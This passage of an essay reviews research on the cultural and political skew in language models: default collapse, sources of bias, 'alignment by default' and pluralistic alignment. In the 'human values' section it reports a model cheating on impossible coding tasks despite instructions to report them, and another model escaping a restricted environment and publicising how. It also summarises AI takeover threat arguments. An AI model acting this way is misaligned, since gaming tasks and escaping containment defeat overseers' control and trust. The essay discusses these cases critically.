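An answer gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. "Depends" averages 1.25 points per annotator, "Acceptable" 1.05 and "Unacceptable" 0.70. If the annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, "Depends" will get the highest reward, and enough training will make it almost the only answer the model gives. "Depends" would come last in a poll of the same people, with 25%. This may be one reason assistants hedge on moral questions, and it could happen even if the annotators were a perfect sample of the public.

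### Losing the ability to take the other side

A narrow default stance would matter less if users could still get the model to take another view. Dierking and colleagues tested whether users can do this by training models towards one side of a disagreement and checking them throughout training. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable courses of action, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on each of six dimensions, once in each direction.

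With supervised fine-tuning, the models' default answers shifted to the trained side on nearly all new questions before the models had gone through the training data once. This included questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. Dierking and colleagues call this change default collapse.

The models also became less steerable. When told to answer according to the opposite view, they increasingly chose the trained side. This took longer in free writing, where some models could still argue for a view they no longer chose in multiple choice. Preference training and reinforcement learning also produced both effects, and a higher $\beta$ made the loss of steerability worse.

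The researchers also asked the models which of two answers expressed a given view, without telling them to adopt it. The models lost the ability to answer correctly at about the same rate as they lost steerability. On most of the questions where steering failed, they could no longer reliably match both views to the right answers, so most of these failures were not refusals.

Much of the damage was reversible. After brief training on which answer expressed which view, Llama's steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, and its default answers mostly stayed on the trained side. A developer could therefore keep a firm default and still let users override it. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice on a nearly identical task.

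The training in this experiment was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial post-training combines many aims. GPT-4.1 mini was already an assistant before the experiment began. The results therefore don't show how much steerability a base model loses when it is trained into a commercial assistant.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent default collapse, in which the developer decides in advance how often each view should appear. Let $p(s)$ be the share of answers that would express view $s$ after ordinary reinforcement learning, and $q(s)$ the developer's target. The best compromise is

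$$p^*(s) \propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0, which ignores the target, to 1, which meets it exactly. In the earlier example, ordinary training produced a split of 88 to 12. With a target of 55 to 45, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 75 to 25. The method changes how often each view appears but keeps the relative probabilities of the answers that express it. Training can therefore still favor good arguments over bad ones on both sides.

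In the practical version, called stance-distribution matching, another model rates the stance of each answer, and training penalizes the gap between the ratings and the target. In two early tests on a Llama model, this moved the model's stances on one cultural dimension closer to the target while training pushed it to one side of another dimension. But because the ratings are pooled over many prompts, a model could meet a target of half individualist answers by always taking the individualist side on half the questions and never on the rest. Someone who asked the same question repeatedly would then see only one view.

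### Facts, customs, prejudice and politics

Tuning doesn't generally damage what a model has learned about populations. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested five pairs of base and tuned models on 94 tasks about US statistics, such as how many people of a certain age and race have health insurance. In every pair, the tuned model did at least as well as the base model. But all the models did badly. On 63 of the tasks, repeating the national average for every group would have scored 46 out of 100, so the models showed little knowledge of how groups differ. The tasks covered health, drug use and home ownership, so they tested knowledge rather than default stances.

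Tuning also doesn't push all models in the same cultural direction. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, had models choose between a local custom and a personal preference. In one case, a host expects guests to take off their shoes, but a guest is uncomfortable doing so. Tuning made a Llama model much more likely to favor the personal preference and a Qwen model slightly more likely. It made DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to favor the custom. These models were small, but the results are enough to show that tuning doesn't always make models more individualist.

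Tuned models can differ from people more predictably on prejudice. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) had people and 11 models rate descriptions of individuals with randomly varied traits. When asked how socially close they could be to each person, German participants gave lower ratings to Muslims and especially to unemployed people. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B gave unemployed people its highest ratings, and some models rated people from Syria above people from Poland or Ukraine.

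Weeber and colleagues found that this tendency towards socially desirable answers was particularly strong in tuned models, and they attribute it to post-training. Many developers would want a model to differ from the public here, so a closer match with human opinion is not always an improvement. However, negative biases persisted in tests that signaled a person's group less openly.

The evidence on politics is harder to interpret. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and five base models. Most of the tests placed the chat models left of center, but the base models showed no such lean. Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive, though some people have taken them as evidence that the lean comes from post-training. About 42% of the base models' responses were invalid. For the rest, the software that sorted responses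 into answers matched a human reader's classifications only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the chat models.

Results differ when models write freely instead of answering a questionnaire. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that base models' policy recommendations for the United States also contained mostly left-leaning views, although the lean was generally milder than in chat models. This method suits base models better than a questionnaire does, because they can write a recommendation without having to pick a listed option.

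### Pretraining and post-training as sources of the skew

The most direct evidence on politics comes from Olmo 3's training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sorted samples of the documents by political leaning. More than nine in ten documents at every stage were neutral or not about politics. Of the rest, 64% leaned left in the pretraining data, 86% in the supervised fine-tuning data and 82% in the preference data.

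Ceron and colleagues tested the models on 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. The base model leaned the same way as its tuned versions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, but less strongly. The base model's stances correlated at 0.92 with those in its pretraining text. At least in this family of models, the lean therefore existed before post-training.

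The correlation is weaker evidence that the text caused the lean, because it is based on only eight issues. The four pretraining datasets in the study also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so almost any of them would have matched the model well.

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, found a similar pattern inside models. They asked, for example, whether a festival should choose a Chinese person, a white American, or either to give a talk on feng shui, when both were equally experienced presenters. They measured how much a model moved away from "either" when one person had a cultural link to the subject. This shift was roughly 9 to 78 times as large in tuned models as in their base versions.

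Yet the same two or three attention heads, components that carry information between words, contributed to the shift in both. Blocking their link between the person and the subject weakened the shift by 9% to 23%. The mechanism therefore seems to form in pretraining and have a much stronger effect after tuning. But the study measured whether models connect customs with groups, not whether they prefer one culture's values.

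Other results suggest a larger role for post-training. In OpinionQA, OpenAI's tuned models moved further from the opinions of conservatives than from those of liberals, and most of the change in which countries OLMo models mention happened during supervised fine-tuning. But reward models built on Llama and Gemma still differed in their values even when their developers used the same preference data.

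The formula for reinforcement learning may explain how these findings can all be true. When there are two possible answers, the odds of answer A over answer B after training are the odds before training multiplied by $e^{\beta(r_A - r_B)}$. The table uses $\beta = 10$ and shows how often the model gives answer A.

| A before training | Annotators who prefer A | A after training |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 60% |
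| 60% | 55% | 92% |
| 40% | 55% | 83% |

If annotators have no preference, a lean the model learned in pretraining survives unchanged. If they share the lean, even slightly, it becomes much stronger, which fits the political results for Olmo 3. If they lean the other way, they can reverse it. Studies may therefore reach different conclusions about whether a lean comes from pretraining or post-training because they cover different subjects, or models with different annotators.

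Measurement problems probably exaggerate the role of post-training. A base model that leans 60 to 40 but answers at random half the time will appear to lean only 55 to 45. If tuning teaches it to stop answering at random, its lean will seem to grow even if nothing else has changed. This could explain some of the apparent neutrality of Rozado's base models and some of the increase that Floro and Benedetto measured.

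To test post-training's role more cleanly, researchers could survey the opinions of different groups of annotators, then tune a copy of the same base model on each group's annotations.

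## Whether these can be called human values

Some AI safety researchers expect training on human text to make AI safer. To predict what people will write, a model has to learn what people care about, so this training may save developers much of the work of giving it human values. The skew in the training text weakens some versions of this argument much more than others.

### Alignment by default

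In AI safety, alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. In the blog post *Alignment By Default*, the researcher John Wentworth argued that this could happen without any special technique. Networks trained only to predict often develop a simple internal signal for a concept such as "tree", for example the activity of a single neuron. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information about a tree that is relevant far from it and drops the rest, such as the position of each molecule. A system with limited capacity needs such summaries to predict well. Wentworth suspects that human values are also a natural abstraction, and gives a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction will develop a simple internal representation of them.

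The next step is later training, where feedback is only a rough guide to what people value. If a model already represents human values, using that representation may be the easiest way to earn good feedback. This works only if the feedback is accurate enough to point to human values but too noisy for the model to learn the quirks of how developers collected it. Wentworth gives this step a 10–20% chance, which makes the whole path about 10% likely (0.7 × 0.1 = 7% and 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%).

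Later writers are more confident. Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues that it is much easier to judge whether a situation is good than to bring it about, and that people discuss values so much that models learn them almost "for free". Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default* (2025) proposes that models learn what is good and bad in pretraining, and that later training quickly pushes them towards the good. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) describes the result of pretraining as a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer and how help differs from harm. In this account, post-training selects from what the model has already learned.

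### Representing values, acting on them and speaking for everyone

"Models learn human values" can mean that a model represents those values and so can predict what people would approve of. It can mean that the model tends to act on them. It can also mean that the values are those of humanity as a whole. Someone can accept any one of these claims and doubt the others without contradiction.

The claim about representation has the best support. The base models in Yu and colleagues' study already distinguished between five kinds of moral concern, and current models can describe the views of many groups. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether GPT-4's apparent respect for moral limits should make some well-known pessimists more hopeful. Barnett stresses that he is not accusing them of having predicted that AI would fail to understand human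 values. The dispute is mostly about whether a system that understands those values will act on them.

The evidence on whether these are human values is mixed. One commenter on Garriga-Alonso's post shared a conversation in which ChatGPT invented quotations from a PDF. Another cited Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when told to report the problem instead. A Cosmos Institute essay describes worse behavior by a later Anthropic model, Mythos, which broke out of a restricted environment and posted how it did so on obscure public websites. The essay treats such behavior as recognizably human corner-cutting and concludes that models "inherit all of us".

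Under that defense, honesty and cheating both count as inherited human values, so hardly any behavior could be evidence against the claim. Cosmos Institute anticipates this problem and proposes a test: if developers could align a system trained on no human content as easily as a language model, pretraining on human text would have contributed little. The test is reasonable, but it concerns whether the values come from people at all, not which people.

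Representing a view and expressing it are less distinct for a base model than for a person. Steven Byrnes writes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that a pretrained model outputs exactly what it expects to see, whereas people can expect something without wanting it. Post-training complicates this. According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, from real people to fictional villains, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. The model can represent the values of all these characters, but its users mostly interact with the Assistant.

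The skew in training text most weakens the claim that models learn the values of humanity as a whole. It does less to weaken the claim that models represent human values, although their estimates of moral values were worst for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The skew affects which human values models act on when nobody specifies any, but it doesn't show that they will fail to act on human values.

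It also exposes a gap in Wentworth's argument. A forester in Finland and one in Ghana mean much the same thing by "tree", but "what people value" may not be a single concept. Suppose a model represents both what people in general value and what American graduates value, and its annotators are American graduates. Their feedback would fit both about equally well, so training would not favor the broader one.

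Cosmos Institute accepts that the prior depends on what is in the corpus, but replies that the important distinction is between values that arise in training and values added afterwards. This does not answer the objection, since values can arise in pretraining and still come mostly from Americans. Millidge leaves the matter open and says that deciding which values to give an AI, perhaps some combination of many people's preferences, is still an immense problem.

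In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026), Rebecca Johnson and colleagues examine how a 2021 base version of GPT-3 summarized laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. The model recast Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty, which is a human value but not the one the policy was meant to express. Language models do not always reflect American values, however. Johnson's *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that on a question about having homosexual neighbors, the answers from Google's PaLM were closest to those of people in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of people in the Netherlands.

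### The case against an unqualified "human"

The values a model learns are human in the sense that some people hold them, or at least wrote them down, just as French is a human language because some people speak it. But the unqualified phrase "human values" suggests that humanity as a whole shares them, and there are three reasons to reject that claim.

Prolific writers have the most influence on pretraining, people who write nothing have almost none, and text is an unreliable record of what people believe. Reweighting the text by population would fix only the first problem. A developer can give more weight to the few Hausa pages in a corpus, but that increases the influence of the people who wrote those pages, not of Hausa speakers who never go online.

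Even sincere convictions are an uncertain guide to what people do. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* argues that the values people endorse in questionnaires predict little of their everyday moral conduct. A model trained on the values people profess could act on them more consistently than people do, or less consistently.

Psychologists made a similar mistake by relying so heavily on WEIRD participants, and computer scientists do the same. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) cites analyses finding that 73% of papers at a leading conference on human–computer interaction, and 84% at one on fairness and accountability, focused on Western populations.

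### Do cultures share a moral core?

If people everywhere agree on the basics, it may hardly matter whose text a model learns from. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) provide the best-known evidence in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*. They theorize that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, so they predict that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behavior: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting earlier possession. They checked this prediction against anthropologists' records of 60 societies. According to *Trust and Cooperation*, the records almost always mentioned these behaviors and described them as good.

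Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported in 2001 that people in many countries rank Schwartz's ten basic values in a similar order, with benevolence, self-direction and universalism near the top and power near the bottom. People from different cultures also agree to some extent about what makes a harm worse. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* reports that both Russian and Western participants judged harmful actions worse than harmful omissions, harm used as a means worse than harm as a side effect, and harm by physical contact worse than harm without it.

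People can agree that seven things are good and still disagree about what to do when they conflict. A manager choosing between a nephew and a better candidate, for example, has to choose between helping kin and allocating a scarce job fairly. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 orders, and two societies could approve of all seven but disagree about most real dilemmas. The surveys suggest something like this, since people nearly everywhere condemn bribery but disagree widely about divorce, abortion and homosexuality.

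The list may also be incomplete. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the cooperation theory neglects disgust, and therefore purity. Zewail and colleagues found that models almost everywhere underestimate how much people care about purity. A developer who took cooperation as the shared core could overlook one of the concerns that models already represent worst.

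Agreement looks much weaker when people have to name values themselves. *Are virtues national, supranational, or universal?* cites a study in which people from seven cultures freely listed the qualities of a good person, and the lists overlapped by only 10%. People may approve of bravery without thinking to mention it, so this result doesn't contradict Curry and colleagues. But a chatbot answering an open question is more like the people making lists, because it also has to select which values to mention.

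A shared intuition isn't necessarily good. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* found that people in Seoul and Los Angeles both judged a harm less wrong if it happened far away or long ago, or if an authority had approved it. Earlier work had found the same tendency in several small-scale societies. If this tendency is part of a shared moral core, many people would rather a widely used AI did not learn it.

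### How far apart are people, compared with an alien AI?

Another reply is that the differences between Finns and Jordanians are tiny compared with the difference between any person and an AI that wants something no person wants. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict such an AI. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, summarized their argument in a December 2025 talk on how human-like a safe AI's motives need to be. In his summary, current methods produce AI with a tangle of alien drives, the world it would like most would be worthless to people, and a superintelligent AI could bring that world about.

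Carlsmith suggests that pretraining makes human concepts available to shape a model's motives, which could make those motives less alien. But Carlsmith mainly argues in the talk that safety does not require exactly the right values. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be safe to work with, and an AI needs perfect values only if it is going to have unlimited power. Carlsmith would rather developers built systems that follow instructions safely, refuse to do terrible things, and do not resist correction or shutdown.

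This is a good reply to fears of catastrophe, because whichever population supplied most of the text almost certainly opposed human extinction. An AI with the average values of people in Finland, Jordan or Ghana would have the same reason not to poison a reservoir.

An AI that advises on divorce, screens job applicants or summarizes a new law has to take positions on which people disagree. How similar human values are compared with an alien mind's is irrelevant to those positions, so that similarity is a poor reply to worries about fairness. Two parties in an election also have nearly identical values compared with a machine built only to make paperclips, but this is no reason to count one party's votes twice.

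Small differences may also grow when a powerful system searches hard for the best outcome. A questioner at Carlsmith's talk pointed out that people who agree about ordinary situations begin to disagree when they consider very unusual options. An AI that cares slightly more about individual freedom and one that cares slightly more about family duty might give similar advice about a Sunday visit but design very different societies. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is concerning, and hopes that fixed refusals to do certain things will hold up better under it than a goal to maximize. He is also wary of giving unlimited power to a human, so even a complete set of human values would not make such power safe.

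Developers may have time to correct mistakes. Jan Leike of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Correcting a cultural skew this way depends on hearing from the people it affects. A company will quickly tell engineers if an AI deletes its files, but a farmer whose views on inheritance the AI leaves out may never contact them.

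### One model, many outlooks

A model's values need not be those of one population if it can represent all of them. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretrained model as a "mixture of personas" made up of all the authors in its corpus, and a suitable prompt can bring out any of them. On this view, the model contains humanity's values even if its default answers favor some of them.

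The steering experiments support only a weak version of this. Prompting a model to answer like a particular group usually left its answers far from the group's, and often produced a stereotype. If a community wrote little, the model may learn about its outlook mainly from missionaries, journalists or census officials, and so imitate what outsiders say about the community rather than its own point of view. Users also have to ask for another outlook, and most people who want help with an email or a school essay will not.

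Aydin and colleagues consider the mixture a weakness because it includes harmful personas that users can bring out. They propose rewriting the training text as the experiences of a single "I" that commits to certain values from the first token onward. There is too much text to rewrite by hand, so they suggest using an existing tuned model. If that model favours Western answers, its bias could spread throughout the new model's training text, leaving fewer competing voices to steer the new model towards.

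### Would matching everyone's opinions be right?

Suppose a developer solved all these problems and built a model whose answers matched the world's opinions exactly. If 5% of people thought it acceptable for a man to hit his wife, then 5% of the model's answers to that question would be that it is acceptable. Most people would not want that, including many who object strongly to Western bias.

Zhou and colleagues studied this tension by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, BLOOM and Qwen answer World Values Survey questions and measuring how closely each model matched WEIRD countries. Part of their method counts how often two rankings of countries put a pair of countries in the same order. Three models then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters, from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa. In manual checks,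 these judgments were 91% accurate.

Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's answers were the closest to those of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries, and BLOOM's were the furthest. The less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, gave more culturally varied answers but were 2% to 4% more likely to give an answer that violated human rights, especially on gender and equality. Some models, for example, gave answers agreeing that "a husband should always know where his wife is". The researchers conclude that models that represent cultures better are also at greater risk of repeating discriminatory beliefs, and that building human rights principles into a model may only partly help.

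The result is weak evidence that cultural variety caused the violations, because the five models also differ in size, age and training. BLOOM is an old model, and if it answered partly at random, its answers would be more varied and it would agree with more discriminatory statements, whatever culture it had learned from. The researchers used one fixed prompt for all the models, which makes the comparison consistent but does not rule out random answers. BLOOM and Qwen were also two of the three judges. It is also debatable whether an opinion about husbands can violate a right the way a law or an act of violence does.

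The standard has its own cultural history. Of the 58 UN members in 1948, 48 voted for the Universal Declaration and eight abstained, among them Saudi Arabia and the Soviet Union. Zhou and colleagues overstate this as broad support from 58 nations, including African, Asian and Latin American states. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. The regional charters partly answer this objection, but governments wrote them, and some of those governments were unelected.

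Whether a document is right doesn't depend on its origins, though. The people with the most to gain from a rule against discrimination are often those whose views a national average hides. A woman who wants a divorce in a country where most people disapprove may find a model that respects the declaration more useful than one that accurately represents her neighbors' views. Weeber and colleagues' results on unemployed people suggest that this applies to rich countries too.

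People's present opinions may also be the wrong target. "Human values" can mean what people say when asked, or what they would conclude after learning more and thinking longer. Models learn from text about the first, and nobody has data on the second. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, connect this problem with the debate in moral philosophy over debunking arguments. These arguments hold that people have less reason to trust a moral belief if evolution gave it to them because it helped their ancestors survive, and not because it was true. The tendency to take distant harms less seriously is a plausible example. If these arguments succeed, an AI should not copy some of the most widely shared human values.

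### Other ways to count

Dierking and colleagues' method for preventing default collapse lets a developer set how often a model expresses each view, but someone still has to choose the target frequencies. The invented example below shows how much these depend on the rule used to choose them. Three countries make up the whole world, and the last column gives the share of each country's people who support some policy.

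| Country | Share of people | Share of text | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| B | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The same opinions can produce a large majority or a tie, depending on how they are weighted. Support is 71.5% when weighted by amount of text, assuming each country's writing reflects its people's opinions. It is 61.5% when each person counts equally and 50% when each country counts equally.

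Giving each person equal weight is the easiest rule to defend, because most elections work that way. But a developer would need surveys to apply it, and it lets large populations outvote small ones on matters that mainly concern the small ones, such as how a minority should bury its dead.

Giving each culture equal weight protects small cultures, but a person in country C then counts 15 times as much as a person in country B. The rule also requires a list of cultures. If country A split in two, its opinions would count twice, and a religious minority spread over many countries might not count at all.

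A model can represent many views without reducing them to one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. An "Overton" model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model can take on a particular perspective when asked. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a given population does, the standard most of the survey research applies.

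Showing the range of reasonable views suits a user who wants to understand the debate over assisted dying. It keeps a popular view from displacing a rare one, and it doesn't require exact percentages. But someone must decide which views are reasonable, and that decision can bring back the skew the method was supposed to remove. The method also works only when the model is giving information, since a program that must accept or reject a loan application cannot present both sides.

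Adapting to the user gives people answers that fit their own values, and models already do this to some extent, as Törnberg and Schimmel found with party politics. But a model has to guess what a user believes, often from little more than language or nationality, and may respond to a stereotype. The user's values are also not the only ones that matter when other people have a stake in the answer, as a daughter does when her father asks whether to let her go to university.

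Deliberation differs from all these rules because it gives people a chance to change their minds. Members of a representative group could hear evidence, argue and recommend how a model should behave. Their conclusions might come closer than any poll to what people would think on reflection. However, such groups are small and expensive, confident speakers can dominate them, and the organizers influence the outcome by choosing the questions and the experts.

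The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, not to discover the true moral theory and build it into AI. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues propose that developers use the theory of voting to decide whose input to collect, in what form, and how to combine it.
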